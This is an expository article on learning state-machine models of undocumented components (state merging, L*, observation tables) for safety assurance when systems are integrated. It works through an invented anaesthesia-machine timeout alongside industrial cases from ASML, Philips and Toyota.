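# Learning How a Component Behaves When Its Supplier Gives No Model: Machine Learning for Assurance at Integration Time

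## What assurance at integration time needs to know about a component

Engineers assemble most large computer-controlled systems from parts that other people made. A *component* is a part or self-contained system that joins with others to form a larger one, as a surgical laser does in an operating theatre. *Integration time* is when components are joined. Engineers may join them over months, or the devices may connect themselves, as when a bedside monitor detects a new pump on the hospital network and starts to read its data. Whoever is responsible for the assembled system must show that it is safe, which requires knowing how each component behaves. This information usually comes from the maker. If the maker gives no description, or an incomplete one, the integrator can run the component on chosen inputs, record it at work, or read its code and documents, and then use machine learning to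 infer a description. The subject draws on safety engineering, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program or machine has a stated property) and the branch of machine learning that reconstructs a machine from its inputs and outputs.

### Two safe devices and a fire

A patient under general anaesthesia usually receives extra oxygen from the anaesthesia machine. Some throat operations use a laser, which can cause burns or even a fire where oxygen is abundant, so the anaesthetist does not enrich the supply for these operations. An engineer could test the laser and the anaesthesia machine separately for years without discovering this danger. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, uses the example in *Trustworthy Self-Integrating Systems* (2016) to show that safe systems do not necessarily combine into a safe system, mainly because their interaction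 can create hazards (potential sources of harm) that none of them has alone.

*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes and engines but not the components inside them, because it needs to consider how the parts interact in one specific system. When a safety property fails, the paper adds, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody anticipated, either through a pathway nobody knew about or because a component behaved unexpectedly along a known one. A fire caused by a surgical laser and an anaesthesia machine is an example of an unknown pathway, because the two interact in the patient's throat without any cable joining them.

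A cable would help by letting the laser request less oxygen from the anaesthesia machine before it fires, but it also creates a known pathway that can fail in several ways. The request has to reach the machine that serves this patient, and a faulty device elsewhere must not be able to lower the oxygen. The anaesthesia machine might receive the request and fail to act on it, so Rushby wants an interlock that prevents the laser from firing until the oxygen has fallen. In an emergency the patient may need enriched oxygen at once, in which case something has to shut off the laser.

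### Devices that exchange models

A patient in intensive care may have a dozen or more devices attached, each running without information about the others. Doctors and nurses combine them into one treatment. Rushby (2016) asks what it would take for the devices to do this themselves, perhaps under an app that states the purpose, with assurance that the result is safe.

His answer begins with a *supplied model*, the maker's machine-readable description of a component's behaviour, assumptions and guarantees. A laser's model might record that the device is a source of energy, that it sends a request before it fires, and that it is safe only in air that is not enriched with oxygen. When two devices are connected, they exchange models, along with an ontology (a formal vocabulary that defines each item of data) and the argument for each device's safety. Theorem provers, programs that search for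 proofs, then analyse the combination.

The central proof uses *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which shows a system safe by showing that each component meets its guarantee when its assumptions about the others hold. Rushby's 2011 paper gives the rule that if component A delivers property p as long as its surroundings deliver q, and component B delivers q as long as its surroundings deliver p, then A and B, each serving as the other's surroundings, together deliver both p and q. Because the proof for each component assumes what the other proof establishes, the rule holds only under certain technical conditions. In the operating theatre, the laser's guarantee that it burns nobody assumes that the oxygen stays low while the beam is on. The prover has to find a guarantee of this, or something that implies it, in the model of the anaesthesia machine.

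The information that assurance needs about a component may well be missing. Makers who design for general use work without knowing about each other, and Rushby thinks it would take luck or unusual foresight for each to write down exactly the assumptions and guarantees that the other needs.

Two more of his hospital examples show how much a model has to contain. In the first, a blood-pressure sensor in an intravenous line gives a reading that needs correction for the difference in height between sensor and patient, and some beds have a height sensor. A program that combines the two has to know whether a given reading already includes the correction, and whether the bed and the intravenous line belong to the same patient. In the second, a pump that gives painkiller when the patient presses a button is connected to a pulse oximeter, a sensor that can warn of an overdose. An app could either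 block button presses when an overdose approaches or approve each press before the pump responds. As long as the connection works, the two designs do much the same thing. If the connection fails, the blocking design no longer protects against overdose, while the approving design at worst leaves the patient in pain. So the integrator needs to know what each component does when messages stop arriving, which is the kind of information that makers leave out. Trapp and Schneider (2014), in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, a survey from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, find that contracts between software components, unless written with safety in mind, cover normal operation and omit how a component fails and which failures of others it can tolerate.

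Where the proof fails, the devices may still be able to work together with extra software between them. One example is a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that watches the running system and reacts to any breach of a stated property. A runtime monitor could read an oxygen sensor and cut the laser's power when the reading passes a limit. Rushby proposes generating this extra software automatically at integration time. A human supplies a template, such as the inequality Ax + By < C, where x and y are program variables and A, B and C are unknown numbers. A solver guesses the three numbers and checks whether the inequality holds for all values of x and y. If it does not, the solver uses the counterexample to choose its next guess.

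The exchange finally produces an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. For the two devices, the claim might be that the beam never meets enriched oxygen, with an argument based on the interlock and tests of the oxygen sensor as evidence. Rushby would like all the doubt in such a case to lie in the evidence and none in the reasoning, but that separation is harder to maintain when some of the evidence is itself an inference.

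### Four levels of ambition

Trapp and Schneider distinguish four levels of how much of this work machines do as the components join. They start from the ordinary sequence of safety engineering, in which people analyse the hazards, verify and test the design, write the safety argument and obtain a certificate. They then move these steps into the running system one at a time, starting with the last, the certificate. *Automated Integration of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems* (Rushby, 2017) adopts the scheme but renames the levels and changes their content somewhat. The right-hand column follows Rushby's version; "V&V" stands for verification and validation.

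| Name in Trapp and Schneider | Name in Rushby | What happens as the components join |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Certificates at Runtime | Unconditionally safe integration | Nothing: each component is safe in any surroundings |
| Safety Cases at Runtime | Conditionally safe integration | A prover checks that the properties of each component satisfy the assumptions of the other |
| V&V at Runtime | Safely managed integration | Some assumptions fail, so software generates a wrapper or monitor that excludes the troublesome cases |
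| Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment at Runtime | Safe integration despite hazards | Software searches for hazards that only the combination has, then excludes them with wrappers and monitors |

A farm tractor illustrates the second row. It must still brake safely with an implement attached, and its software needs the implement's weight, centre of gravity and braking performance to establish that it can.

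The first row needs qualifying. For Trapp and Schneider, a certificate is usually conditional, since the assurance of any single subsystem rests on assumptions about the rest. They add that a combination can be unsafe even when it meets every stated demand, so further checks are often necessary. Rushby's 2017 paper considers components with no assumptions and concludes that any combination of them is also safe. But his 2016 lecture, *Assurance in the Internet of Things And for Automated Driving*, warned that at this level the composed system may not be safe. The two statements are compatible only if "safe" in the 2017 paper covers every harm to which the component could contribute, in any surroundings. The laser fails that standard, and it is hard to think of a device that acts on the physical world and meets it, so for most purposes assurance work starts at the second row.

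The 2016 lecture rated the first level feasible at the time, the second "tomorrow", the third soon, and the fourth infeasible. By 2017 Rushby called the fourth at least conceivable, but said he had no experience of automating hazard analysis in this way and knew of nobody who had. Trapp and Schneider expected safety authorities to accept certificates most readily and automated hazard analysis hardly at all, because acceptance falls as the system takes over more of the expert's responsibility. They had no practical experience either, and called this a qualitative estimate.

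### When the model is missing or incomplete

From the second level upwards, the method depends on what the makers supply. Rushby's 2017 paper describes automated proof as a sophisticated search over the models and arguments that come with the components. The success of the search depends partly on the quality of those models, which human experts write. On his account, automation moves the expertise from designing the combined system to writing the models. If the maker wrote no model, that expertise is missing and the prover has nothing to search.

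An incomplete model may be worse, because the search still runs. Rushby sketches how automated hazard analysis would find the fire. A shared model of the surroundings records that a source of energy together with a large flow of oxygen can cause a burn. The laser's model records that it is a source of energy, and the anaesthesia machine's model records that it can produce a large flow of oxygen, so a search over the three models finds the hazard. If the laser's maker described the power settings and the foot pedal in detail but never classed the device as a source of energy, the search would finish without listing a burn hazard, and its result would look the same as for a combination that has none.

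Esterle, Porter and Woodcock (2021), in *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System*, consider an unfamiliar component that has already joined a system. In their example, green robots with a single owner are assembling themselves into a shape when a red robot from elsewhere joins and completes it. An outside observer could confirm the shape, but it is harder to establish whether the structure is stable, because that depends on information from each robot and the red robot's abilities may be unknown. Different owners may also use different vocabularies, and a malign system may send false information. To deal with differences in vocabulary, they suggest that systems could work out meanings through play and controlled experiments, under rules that keep the experiments from endangering anyone. They also say that verification of such systems had received very little attention.

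A *learned property* is any statement about a component's behaviour that the maker did not supply and that somebody infers from queries, runs, code or documents. For example, an engineer might infer from a week of logs that a pump stops if no message arrives for five seconds. Experiment is another way to learn such a property.

Rushby gave learning only a small role. In one line of the 2016 lecture, on connected devices, he says that future systems will likely use learning "to infer properties beyond supplied models". The 2016 paper uses explicit learning only for safety envelopes, which are conservative limits that a system learns under calm conditions and then monitors in operation to defend against noisy sensors, erratic components and attacks. In the 2011 paper, an algorithm called L* can calculate the weakest assumptions about a component's surroundings under which it still delivers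 its property, but only if engineers already have the component as a concrete state machine. None of the three uses learning to replace a model that the maker never wrote. He also says in the lecture that in automated driving, systems based on learning offer "almost no purchase for assurance". This gives some idea of his expectations, but it does not settle the matter, because the remark concerns learning inside a product, whereas an integrator would use learning to find out about one.

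### An anaesthesia machine with an undocumented timeout

The machine in this example is invented. It accepts two inputs: r, a request for reduced oxygen, and t, the passing of one time step. After each input it outputs L for low oxygen or H for high. About r, the manual states only that it reduces the oxygen. It omits that the machine returns to high oxygen at the third time step after the last r, and the laser's maker does not know this. The designers may have had a good reason for the timeout, such as protecting a patient who would otherwise stay on low oxygen because somebody forgot to restore it.

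Inside, the machine has three states, and it starts in E.

| State | On r | On t |
|---|---|---|
| E | go to A, output L | stay in E, output H |
| A | stay in A, output L | go to B, output L |
| B | go to A, output L | go to E, output L |

This is a *state machine*, a model with finitely many states in which each input leads to a next state and an output. The inputs r t t t produce the outputs L L L H. A new request restarts the count, so r t r t t t produces L L L L L H. The second time step after a request returns the machine to E with the output still at L, and the output rises to H only at the next step, so E does not stand for the current oxygen level.

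The integrator has the manual and the machine but cannot see the table. The integrator can still make an *output query*, which means running the component on a chosen input sequence and recording its outputs. For example, the query r t returns L L. A learning algorithm uses such answers to build a *hypothesis*, its current model of the component. One hypothesis that fits both the manual and the query r t has two states and keeps the oxygen low forever after the first r. An *equivalence query* is the question of whether the hypothesis behaves exactly like the component. Here the answer is no, but nobody can put that question directly to a sealed box, so in practice testers approximate it with more output queries.

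A model can also err by allowing too much or too little. An *over-approximation* allows everything the component can do, and perhaps more. For this machine, a model in which r always gives L, and t may give either L or H at any time, is an over-approximation. An *under-approximation* allows only things the component can do, and perhaps not all of them, such as a list containing only the recorded run r t with outputs L L. The two-state hypothesis is neither, because for the inputs r t t t it allows the outputs L L L L, which the machine never produces, and excludes L L L H, which the machine always produces.

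The difference affects how an integrator should read the manual's one sentence. If the integrator assumes that anything the manual leaves open may happen, the sentence gives the over-approximation, and a prover cannot conclude from it that the oxygen stays low while the laser fires, which is inconvenient but correct. If the integrator instead assumes that the sentence is complete, so that only r affects the oxygen, the result is the two-state hypothesis, and a prover will readily confirm that a single request is enough for an operation of any length.

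## Choosing what to learn and where the evidence comes from

Before running any algorithm, the integrator of the laser and the anaesthesia machine has to decide how much of the machine's behaviour to learn, whether to query the machine or record it in use, and how to connect it to the learning program.

### How much of the behaviour to learn

A full model agrees with the component on every input sequence, so it could be used to check any requirement on any system the component later joins. However, much of the effort of learning it goes into functions that the current system never calls. Xie and Dang, in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components*, point out that makers generally build several sets of functions into one component, and that testing all of them is expensive and sometimes infeasible.

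Learning only the part of the behaviour that the new system will use takes less work. In *Model Inference and Comparison for Software Evolution in Large Component-Based Systems*, Hendriks (2024) did this for a controller at ASML, a Dutch company that makes the lithography machines used in chip production. The controller has 591 inputs and 25 workflows. Hendriks chose five of the workflows and learned each separately, using between 2 and 30 inputs. Another method, contextual learning, keeps all the inputs but learns only the sequences that the rest of the system can send. Both methods leave the rest of the component out of the model, so the integrator has to show that the system never leaves the learned part, even after a fault. For example, if the laser's software restarts during an operation and sends a start-up message that was left out of the learning, the model gives no prediction.

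The smallest target is the single condition on which the system's requirement depends. For the laser, the oxygen must stay low while the beam is on. The condition the anaesthesia machine must meet depends on how the laser uses the machine, so the integrator needs a way to calculate that condition from the laser's design.

### Deriving the condition from the requirement

Xie and Dang's 2004 algorithm does this calculation. They start with a component buyer's usual options: trusting the maker's tests, retesting the component alone, or testing the assembled system. They rule out relying on the maker's tests where reliability matters, citing the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in 1996 after its developers reused Ariane 4 software without substantial testing in the new rocket. Testing the component alone has no clear stopping point, and some systems cannot be shut down to test the whole.

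The method combines testing with model checking, in which a program explores every state of a finite system to check whether a requirement holds. The integrator has a complete state machine for the host (the rest of the system) but cannot see inside the component. The component must be deterministic, so that the same inputs from the same starting point always give the same outputs. It must also have a reset that returns it to its starting state, and the integrator must know an upper bound, m, on its number of states.

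The algorithm first searches the host alone for paths that would decide the requirement, such as a path to a forbidden state. If some path needs no communication with the component, or if no path exists, it can decide the requirement without testing the component. Otherwise, it keeps the part of the host's graph containing these paths and labels each step with the input the host would send and the output it would have to receive. It then walks through this graph while running the component, following steps whose labels match the real output. If no label matches, it resets the component and tries another branch.

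Suppose the laser sends r once and then fires for as long as the surgeon holds the pedal down. The forbidden state is "beam on, output H". The system reaches it only if the anaesthesia machine answers r with L, then any number of t inputs with L, and then a t with H. The machine must never produce such a sequence. On the test r t t t it outputs L L L H, so the design fails after four inputs.

Suppose an engineer changes the laser so that it sends r before every time step of firing. Then the only input sequence that matters is r t r t and so on, and every t in it must get the answer L. If the integrator knows that the machine has at most three states, six inputs from a reset are enough to check this. The fourth r t pair must begin in the same state as an earlier pair, and from there the outputs repeat. So if all six answers are L, the answer will be L throughout an operation of any length,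 and the integrator can rely on this without learning that the machine has a timeout.

The argument fails if m is too small. An anaesthesia machine that raised the oxygen at the 600th time step after a request would need at least 600 states to count that far. If the integrator assumed at most ten, then for the laser that sends a single request, they would wrongly take ten answers of L in a row as proof that the oxygen stays low. Xie and Dang take m as given, as is conventional in this kind of testing, but a maker who supplies no model will seldom supply a reliable m.

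In one of their examples, a host passes messages to a component that may refuse them, and some message must eventually get through. They conclude that this requirement holds exactly when the component does not refuse m − 1 times in a row. The number should be m, because a two-state component that refuses the first message and accepts the second meets the requirement but fails their condition. Their pseudocode for the basic search runs the extra round, so anyone implementing the method should follow the pseudocode rather than the examples.

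They estimate that the longest test grows with n·m², where n is the number of states in the host. They call the estimate preliminary, and they had not yet implemented the algorithm. They argue against recovering the component's whole state machine by testing before checking the requirement, because this uses tests on behaviour that the host can never trigger. However, the derived condition holds for only one host and one requirement. If the component changes but its interface does not, the integrator can reuse the labelled graph and repeat the tests. With a new laser, the integrator has to start again.

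### Queries or recordings

An integrator can obtain evidence by querying a component or by recording it at work. Querying can create situations that rarely arise, such as three time steps without a new request. It requires a spare copy of the component, because sending arbitrary requests to a machine that is keeping a patient asleep would be unsafe. A component queried in isolation also lacks its usual partners and network load, so behaviour that depends on them may not appear.

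A recording shows the component working with its real partners, data and delays, and collecting it barely disturbs the system. It cannot show how the component would behave in situations that did not occur during recording. Even a large number of recordings from a hospital where every laser operation was short would contain no timeout.

Engineers at the medical technology company Philips tried both queries and recordings. In *Reverse Engineering of Legacy Software Interfaces to a Model-Based Approach*, Schuts, Hooman and colleagues explain why they switched from queries to recordings. Queries need an adapter between the component and the learner. The component may not accept every input at every moment, and it may send no output or several outputs after an input. Frequent resets take time, and learning is harder if the component responds differently to the same query. The team accepted that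 a model learned from recordings might be less complete because engineers were going to edit it by hand. Hendriks also switched from queries to recordings because queries took too long, but he notes that the two can be combined, using recordings to build a first model and queries to fill its gaps.

### What an algorithm makes of four recordings

State merging is the usual way to learn from recordings, and *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes it in a general form. Suppose somebody recorded the invented anaesthesia machine in four short sessions, each beginning in the machine's starting state.

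| Recording | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t t | H H |
| 2 | r t r t | L L L L |
| 3 | r r t | L L L |
| 4 | t r t t | H L L L |

The algorithm first builds a tree with one state for every beginning of a recording, including the empty beginning. Here the tree has twelve states. It reproduces the four recordings and nothing else, so it is an under-approximation.

The algorithm then merges states to obtain a smaller machine that also covers inputs nobody recorded. Two states can merge if the recordings give no conflicting outputs for them. Merging two states may force further merges, because the states that follow them on the same input and output must then merge too. The algorithm starts with the states nearest the start and keeps a list of those it has found to be distinct.

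1. It compares the state after r with the start. On t, the start gives H and the state after r gives L, so the two stay separate.
2. The state after t merges with the start, since both give H on t. This forces the state after t r to merge with the state after r, so the end of recording 4 now counts as evidence about r t t, with outputs L L L.
3. The state after r t gives L on t, so it differs from the start. Nothing in the recordings separates it from the state after r, and the two merge.
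4. The state after r r merges with the state after r for the same reason.

The result is the wrong two-state hypothesis that came from reading the manual's single sentence as complete. In that hypothesis, the oxygen stays low forever after the first request, and this reproduces all four recordings perfectly.

If the person at the machine in session 4 had waited one more time step, the recording would have been t r t t t with outputs H L L L H. The same procedure could not then have merged the state after r t with the state after r, because two more time steps give L H from the first and L L from the second. It would have kept three states and returned the machine's true table.

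Choosing merges by a different rule does not help with the shorter recordings. Von Berg and Aichernig describe a variant that scores each possible merge by how many states it combines without a conflict and picks the highest-scoring one. On the four recordings it also ends with the two-state machine. Merging states assumes that situations with no recorded difference are the same, which is reasonable only if the recordings are rich enough. In *Constructive Model Inference*, Hooimeijer, Geilen and colleagues cite a 1967 proof by Mark Gold that observations alone cannot support accurate generalisation. It also requires other information, such as examples of runs that can never happen or knowledge of how the system works.

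### The layer between the learner and the component

The learner works with a few symbols, such as r, t, L and H. A real anaesthesia machine would receive network messages with a patient number, a message number and a target concentration, and would report a measured percentage. An abstraction layer translates between the two by turning r into a complete message, sending it, and turning the returned reading into L or H. Most of the practical difficulties of querying appear in this layer.

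The component has to be in the same state at the start of every query. Hendriks isolated each component's software from its surroundings and started a fresh copy for every query. He kept a pool of 100 copies so that the learner seldom had to wait. In his largest experiment, about 235,000 queries reached the component in 17.4 hours. If each query had needed a one-minute restart of a single physical device, the restarts alone would have taken more than five months.

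*Asynchronous outputs.* The learning algorithm requires exactly one output after each input. ASML's components often send a request to another component, carry on working and deal with the reply later. Hendriks treated such a reply as an input that the learner may send at any time. The learner can therefore try an early reply, a late one or a report of failure. It will also try replies to requests that the component never sent, so the layer answers those itself with the symbol "rejected". The layer can attach outputs that need no real answer, such as notifications, to the next ordinary output so that the learner still receives one symbol.

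His components had no timeouts. For the anaesthesia machine, the layer has to offer waiting as an input, t, and somebody has to choose how long t lasts. If t were ten times shorter, the model would need about ten times as many states. Without t, the learner could only send r, would always receive L, and would return a model with a single state in which the oxygen is always low.

*Apparent nondeterminism.* A deterministic component may give different answers to queries that the learner treats as the same. Schuts and colleagues describe a power control unit that moves from off to on through a transitional state. A request for its state during the change may return "transitioning" or "on", depending on how much time has passed. The layer can also cause the problem. If the anaesthesia machine ignored any message whose number it had already seen, and the layer sometimes reused numbers, r would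 lower the oxygen only some of the time. An algorithm for deterministic machines cannot fit both answers into one model. The integrator has to find the cause and refine the alphabet, in this case by splitting r into a request with a new number and one with an old number.

Contradictory answers are at least a sign to the integrator that the layer is hiding something, but there is no such sign if the layer always fills in the same value. Suppose it puts the right patient's number into every request. The model will show that the machine obeys requests, but not whether it also obeys a request meant for the patient next door, which is one of the ways the cable between laser and machine can fail. Outputs have the same problem. If the layer reports L for anything below 40 per cent oxygen, the model will not show a rise from 21 to 35 per cent.

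Hendriks deliberately made two such choices. He filled in the arguments of function calls with default values such as zero, changing some by hand where necessary, because the components he studied pass data along and do not base decisions on it. He also allowed at most one outstanding asynchronous call of each function, because the model might otherwise be infinite. The model therefore omits any behaviour that appears only when two calls of the same function are outstanding. He acknowledges that the result may be an under-approximation, an over-approximation or a mixture of both.

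### Querying components at ASML

Hendriks learned models of the five workflows of the wafer exposure controller and of one complete component, a driver for measuring equipment. A code generator produced most of the connection. Setting up each experiment took up to a few hours, much of it spent finding sensible arguments for function calls. Each experiment ran for 24 hours, but the times below are how long the learner took to reach its largest model.

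| What he learned | Inputs | States in the model | Queries that reached the component | Time | Comparison with the source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow 1 | 2 | 50 | 95 | 23 seconds | Complete |
| Workflow 2 | 6 | 23 | 132 | 5 seconds | Complete |
| Workflow 3 | 25 | 71 | 7,005 | 36 minutes | Incomplete |
| Workflow 4 | 26 | 55 | 4,329 | 2.1 hours | Incomplete |
| Workflow 5 | 30 | 71 | 24,468 | 1.6 hours | Incomplete |
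| Measurement driver | 25 | 917 | 234,986 | 17.4 hours | No gap found |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The driver has more than ten times as many states as any workflow, yet workflows 3 to 5 were the ones the learner failed to learn fully. They require other workflows to have run first, and random-looking tests rarely hit the exact sequence that leads to the behaviour of interest. Hendriks found the gaps by reading the source code and writing out valid runs of 86, 100 and 101 inputs, which the learned models did not allow. The driver's model did allow the run he wrote for it, but he says only that this gives some confidence.

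An integrator with a sealed component could not make this comparison. Workflow 3 reached its final model after 36 minutes, and more than 23 further hours of testing found no errors in it, even though it was incomplete. From outside, this looks the same as workflow 1, whose model was complete. Many hours of testing that find no errors are therefore weak evidence that a model is complete when the component's important behaviour appears only after a long preparation.

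### Logs and a known architecture at ASML

To learn larger systems, Hooimeijer and colleagues used knowledge of how ASML builds its software instead of guessing which states to merge. Each component handles one task at a time. A task starts when the component receives a request or a reply, and runs without interruption until the component is idle again. They split the log by component, then split each component's log into tasks. They built a small model of each function from the tasks, combined these into component models that allow tasks to repeat in any order, and joined the component models through models of the message buffers.

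Letting the model repeat tasks in any order goes beyond what the log contains, but here the architecture justifies it. If the software meets the method's assumptions, the model provably allows every recorded run, allows nothing the real system cannot do, and only grows as more logs are added. Under those assumptions, this is a much stronger guarantee than state merging can offer.

They tried it on the subsystem that exposes a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made. The log covered about 11 seconds and contained around 100,000 events in 33 components. For most components, the model had roughly a hundredth as many states as the log had events. The exception was the component that directs the exposure, whose whole log was a single task of more than 5,000 events. The researchers reduced its model to about 300 states by folding repetitions and removing steps that affected no other component.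 The assembled model had about 10¹⁰ states.

Parts of the software did not meet the assumptions. The researchers assumed that the working software has no deadlocks, situations in which nothing further can happen, so they searched the model for deadlocks and treated each one as an error in the model. One component asked two others for a service and replied to its client once both had answered. The model handled the two answers independently, so it allowed two replies to the client, or none. In another case the log omitted a component that passed a signal on, so an event in the model could happen without a cause. The researchers corrected both errors by adding small hand-written state machines. They also asked ASML's experts when a certain step could be skipped, and learned that this happened in only one particular repetition.

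The corrected model allowed the log it was built from. ASML's experts, who had doubted the models that earlier methods inferred from logs, called it remarkably accurate. Agreement with its own log is weak evidence about unrecorded behaviour, so the claim of accuracy depends on the experts' judgement and the proof. A deadlock search finds only the excess behaviours that block the system, so any others would remain in the model. ASML could use the method because it knew the architecture, controlled the software that carries the messages and employed people who understood the components. Someone who assembles parts from several makers may control the messages but not know the architecture or have people who understand the components.

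### Legacy interfaces at Philips

Schuts and colleagues worked one interface at a time. Their business unit at Philips makes systems for image-guided therapy and describes its new major interfaces in a language called ComMA, which covers the operations, their permitted order and their timing. A generator uses each description to produce documentation, a simulator and a runtime monitor. Hundreds of older interfaces had no such description, and describing them all by hand would have taken a great deal of work.

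In their procedure, a program converts the interface's existing header file, which lists the operations, into ComMA. Engineers record the interface in use, for example by capturing network traffic, and a learner infers a state machine and timing constraints from the recording. The generated monitor then checks the recording against the learned model. The engineers give the states meaningful names, merge some and add missing behaviour in small steps, running the monitor after each change.

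Including time is useful for assurance. The authors regard violated timing assumptions as an important source of errors, and interface descriptions almost never state these assumptions. In their power control unit example, the reply to a request for the current state must come between 2.4 and 3.8 milliseconds after the request. An interval learned from recordings reflects only the delays that occurred in them, so a slower reply under heavier load might be normal for the component and still break the rule.

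The monitor first checks the model against the recording that produced it. This check should always succeed if the learner works, and the paper describes it as mainly a consistency check. It becomes more useful during editing, when it catches changes that exclude something the component did, though it cannot catch changes that permit something the component never does. The engineer must still decide whether the model is complete, using domain knowledge or design documents. Philips could work this way because its engineers wanted a draft to correct, but an integrator who has only the recordings would have no other information to correct it with.

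## Learning a state machine by querying the component

The four recordings of the anaesthesia machine gave a wrong model because nobody waited three time steps after a request. With queries, the learning program chooses the inputs, so it could wait that long. But nothing initially leads the standard algorithm, L*, to wait, so it starts with the same mistake. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L* for machines that only accept or reject an input sequence. Researchers later adapted it to machines that give an output after every input, which is the kind an integrator usually has.

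L* works only under conditions that Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019) set out in *Model Learning*, a survey of the field. The component must behave like a machine with finitely many states, and it must have a reset. The learner must know the component's inputs in advance and get answers to equivalence queries. Ali and colleagues point out that the result is no longer certain when testing replaces those answers.

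### The observation table

The algorithm keeps the answers to its output queries in an *observation table*. Each row belongs to a prefix, an input sequence that takes the component from its starting state to some state. Each column belongs to a suffix, an input sequence to run after the prefix. The entry holds the outputs the component gives during the suffix. *Compositional Learning for Interleaving Parallel Automata*, by Labbaf, Groote and colleagues, defines a version for machines with outputs, in which the table begins with the empty prefix and one column for each input.

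If two prefixes have different rows, they lead to different states, because the component behaved differently after them. Prefixes with equal rows may lead to the same state, and L* assumes they do until a counterexample shows otherwise. The upper part of the table holds one prefix for each state found so far, and the lower part holds each of those prefixes extended by one input. The table is *closed* when every lower row equals some upper row. A lower row that matches no upper row belongs to a new state, so L* moves its prefix to the upper part, adds that prefix's extensions to the lower part and runs queries to fill in the missing entries.

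For the anaesthesia machine, the upper part of the table starts with the empty prefix and the lower part with r and t. The row for t equals the row for the empty prefix. The row for r differs, since a time step after a request gives L instead of H. The algorithm therefore moves r to the upper part and adds r r and r t to the lower part. Both of their rows match the row for r, so the table is closed after ten entries.

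| Prefix | Suffix r | Suffix t | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | L | H | first state |
| r | L | L | second state |
| t | L | H | equals the first state |
| r r | L | L | equals the second state |
| r t | L | L | equals the second state |

The hypothesis has one state for each upper row. To find where an input leads from a state, the algorithm adds the input to the state's prefix and finds the upper row that matches the row of the longer sequence. The output is the entry in the state's row under that input. From the first state, r leads to the second with output L, and t leads back to the first with output H. From the second state, both inputs lead back to the second with output L. Under this hypothesis, the oxygen stays low for ever after a single request.

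State merging produced the same hypothesis from the recordings for the same reason. The longest of the ten queries has three inputs, so no query reaches the third time step after a request.

### From the counterexample to the correct machine

Suppose a tester checks the hypothesis by running r t t t. The machine outputs L L L H, but the hypothesis predicts L L L L. The algorithm must then find which of its assumptions about equal states was wrong.

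The algorithm does this by replacing longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the prefix that stands for the same state in the hypothesis. The beginning r already stands for the second state, so replacing it changes nothing, and the run still ends in H. The beginning r t also belongs to the second state, so it is replaced with r. The run becomes r t t, which ends in L. The machine is therefore in different states after r and after r t. The remaining inputs, t t, distinguish these states, so the algorithm adds t t as a third column.

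In this column the row for r has L L, because the output is still low two time steps after a request. The row for r t has L H and no longer equals any upper row, so the algorithm moves it up and adds r t r and r t t below. The table is then closed again and has 21 entries.

| Prefix | Suffix r | Suffix t | Suffix t t | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | L | H | H H | state E |
| r | L | L | L L | state A |
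| r t | L | L | L H | state B |
| t | L | H | H H | equals E |
| r r | L | L | L L | equals A |
| r t r | L | L | L L | equals A |
| r t t | L | H | H H | equals E |

The three upper rows correspond to the machine's real states, and the lower rows give its transitions. From B, for example, t leads to the row for r t t, which matches the row for E, and the entry for B under t gives the output L. The hypothesis is now identical to the table inside the machine. Each run also gives the outputs of every shorter run it begins with, so eight runs totalling 30 inputs would fill all 21 entries.

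Angluin's original version instead puts every beginning of the counterexample, r t t t, into the upper part. Several upper rows may then be equal, so it also needs a consistency check, which requires equal upper rows to stay equal after each possible input. Here r and r t have equal rows in the first two columns, but adding t to each gives r t and r t t, whose rows differ. The check therefore produces the same suffix, t t, but the final table has 33 entries instead of 21.

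### How many queries it takes

*Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration* (Fujinami, Waga and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for the version with one added suffix. For a component with n states and ℓ inputs, and counterexamples at most m inputs long, the number of output queries grows no faster than ℓn² + n log m, and the number of equivalence queries grows no faster than n.

The bounds follow from the shape of the table. The upper part has at most n rows, so the whole table has at most nℓ + 1 rows. Every counterexample adds one column and reveals at least one new state, so there are fewer than n counterexamples. Multiplying rows by columns gives the term ℓn². Analysing the counterexamples adds the term n log m, because a binary search over the possible replacements takes about log m queries for each counterexample. Fujinami and colleagues begin with a single column, whereas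 starting with one column per input, as in the example, adds about ℓ²n entries.

If every equivalence query gets a true answer, L* always ends with the smallest machine that behaves exactly like the component. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that the number of queries grows only as a low power of the machine's size, which earlier proofs had shown on paper. An integrator therefore has little reason to doubt the algorithm, but does have reason to doubt the abstraction layer and the testing that replaces the equivalence query.

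A longer timeout makes the counterexample harder to find. Suppose the anaesthesia machine raised the oxygen at the 600th time step after a request instead of the third. L* would begin with the same ten entries and the same two-state hypothesis. A single counterexample, r followed by 600 time steps, would then reveal all 600 states, because it adds a suffix of 599 time steps that gives each state a different row. The final table would have 3,603 entries, which a learning program can easily fill. But tests with randomly chosen inputs would be unlikely to find that counterexample, because they almost never contain 600 time steps in a row without a request.

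### Learning the parts of a system under construction

Fujinami and colleagues, two of whom work at Toyota, consider an integrator such as a carmaker, which assembles components from many suppliers. It can query each component directly before assembly and knows how the components will connect. Most other work on learning a system part by part assumes that the learner can query only the whole system, as with an old system whose parts nobody can reach.

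Learning the components separately can greatly reduce the number of states to learn. Four components with ten states each can have up to 10,000 combined states, but only 40 states if they are learned one at a time. Learning every component in full would still include functions that the system never uses, which Fujinami and colleagues call *component redundancies*. Their algorithm leaves these out as follows.

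1. The algorithm keeps a separate observation table for each component and fills it by querying that component.
2. It connects the current hypotheses in the same way as the real components will be connected, and explores the combinations of states that the connected hypotheses can reach.
3. For each combination it works out which inputs each component could receive there, and adds only those inputs to the tables.
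4. When the tables need no more entries, testers compare the connected hypotheses with the whole system.
5. If a test finds a difference, the algorithm runs the same inputs through the real components and records every message between them. It finds a component whose output was wrong in the hypothesis and uses the inputs which that component received as its counterexample.

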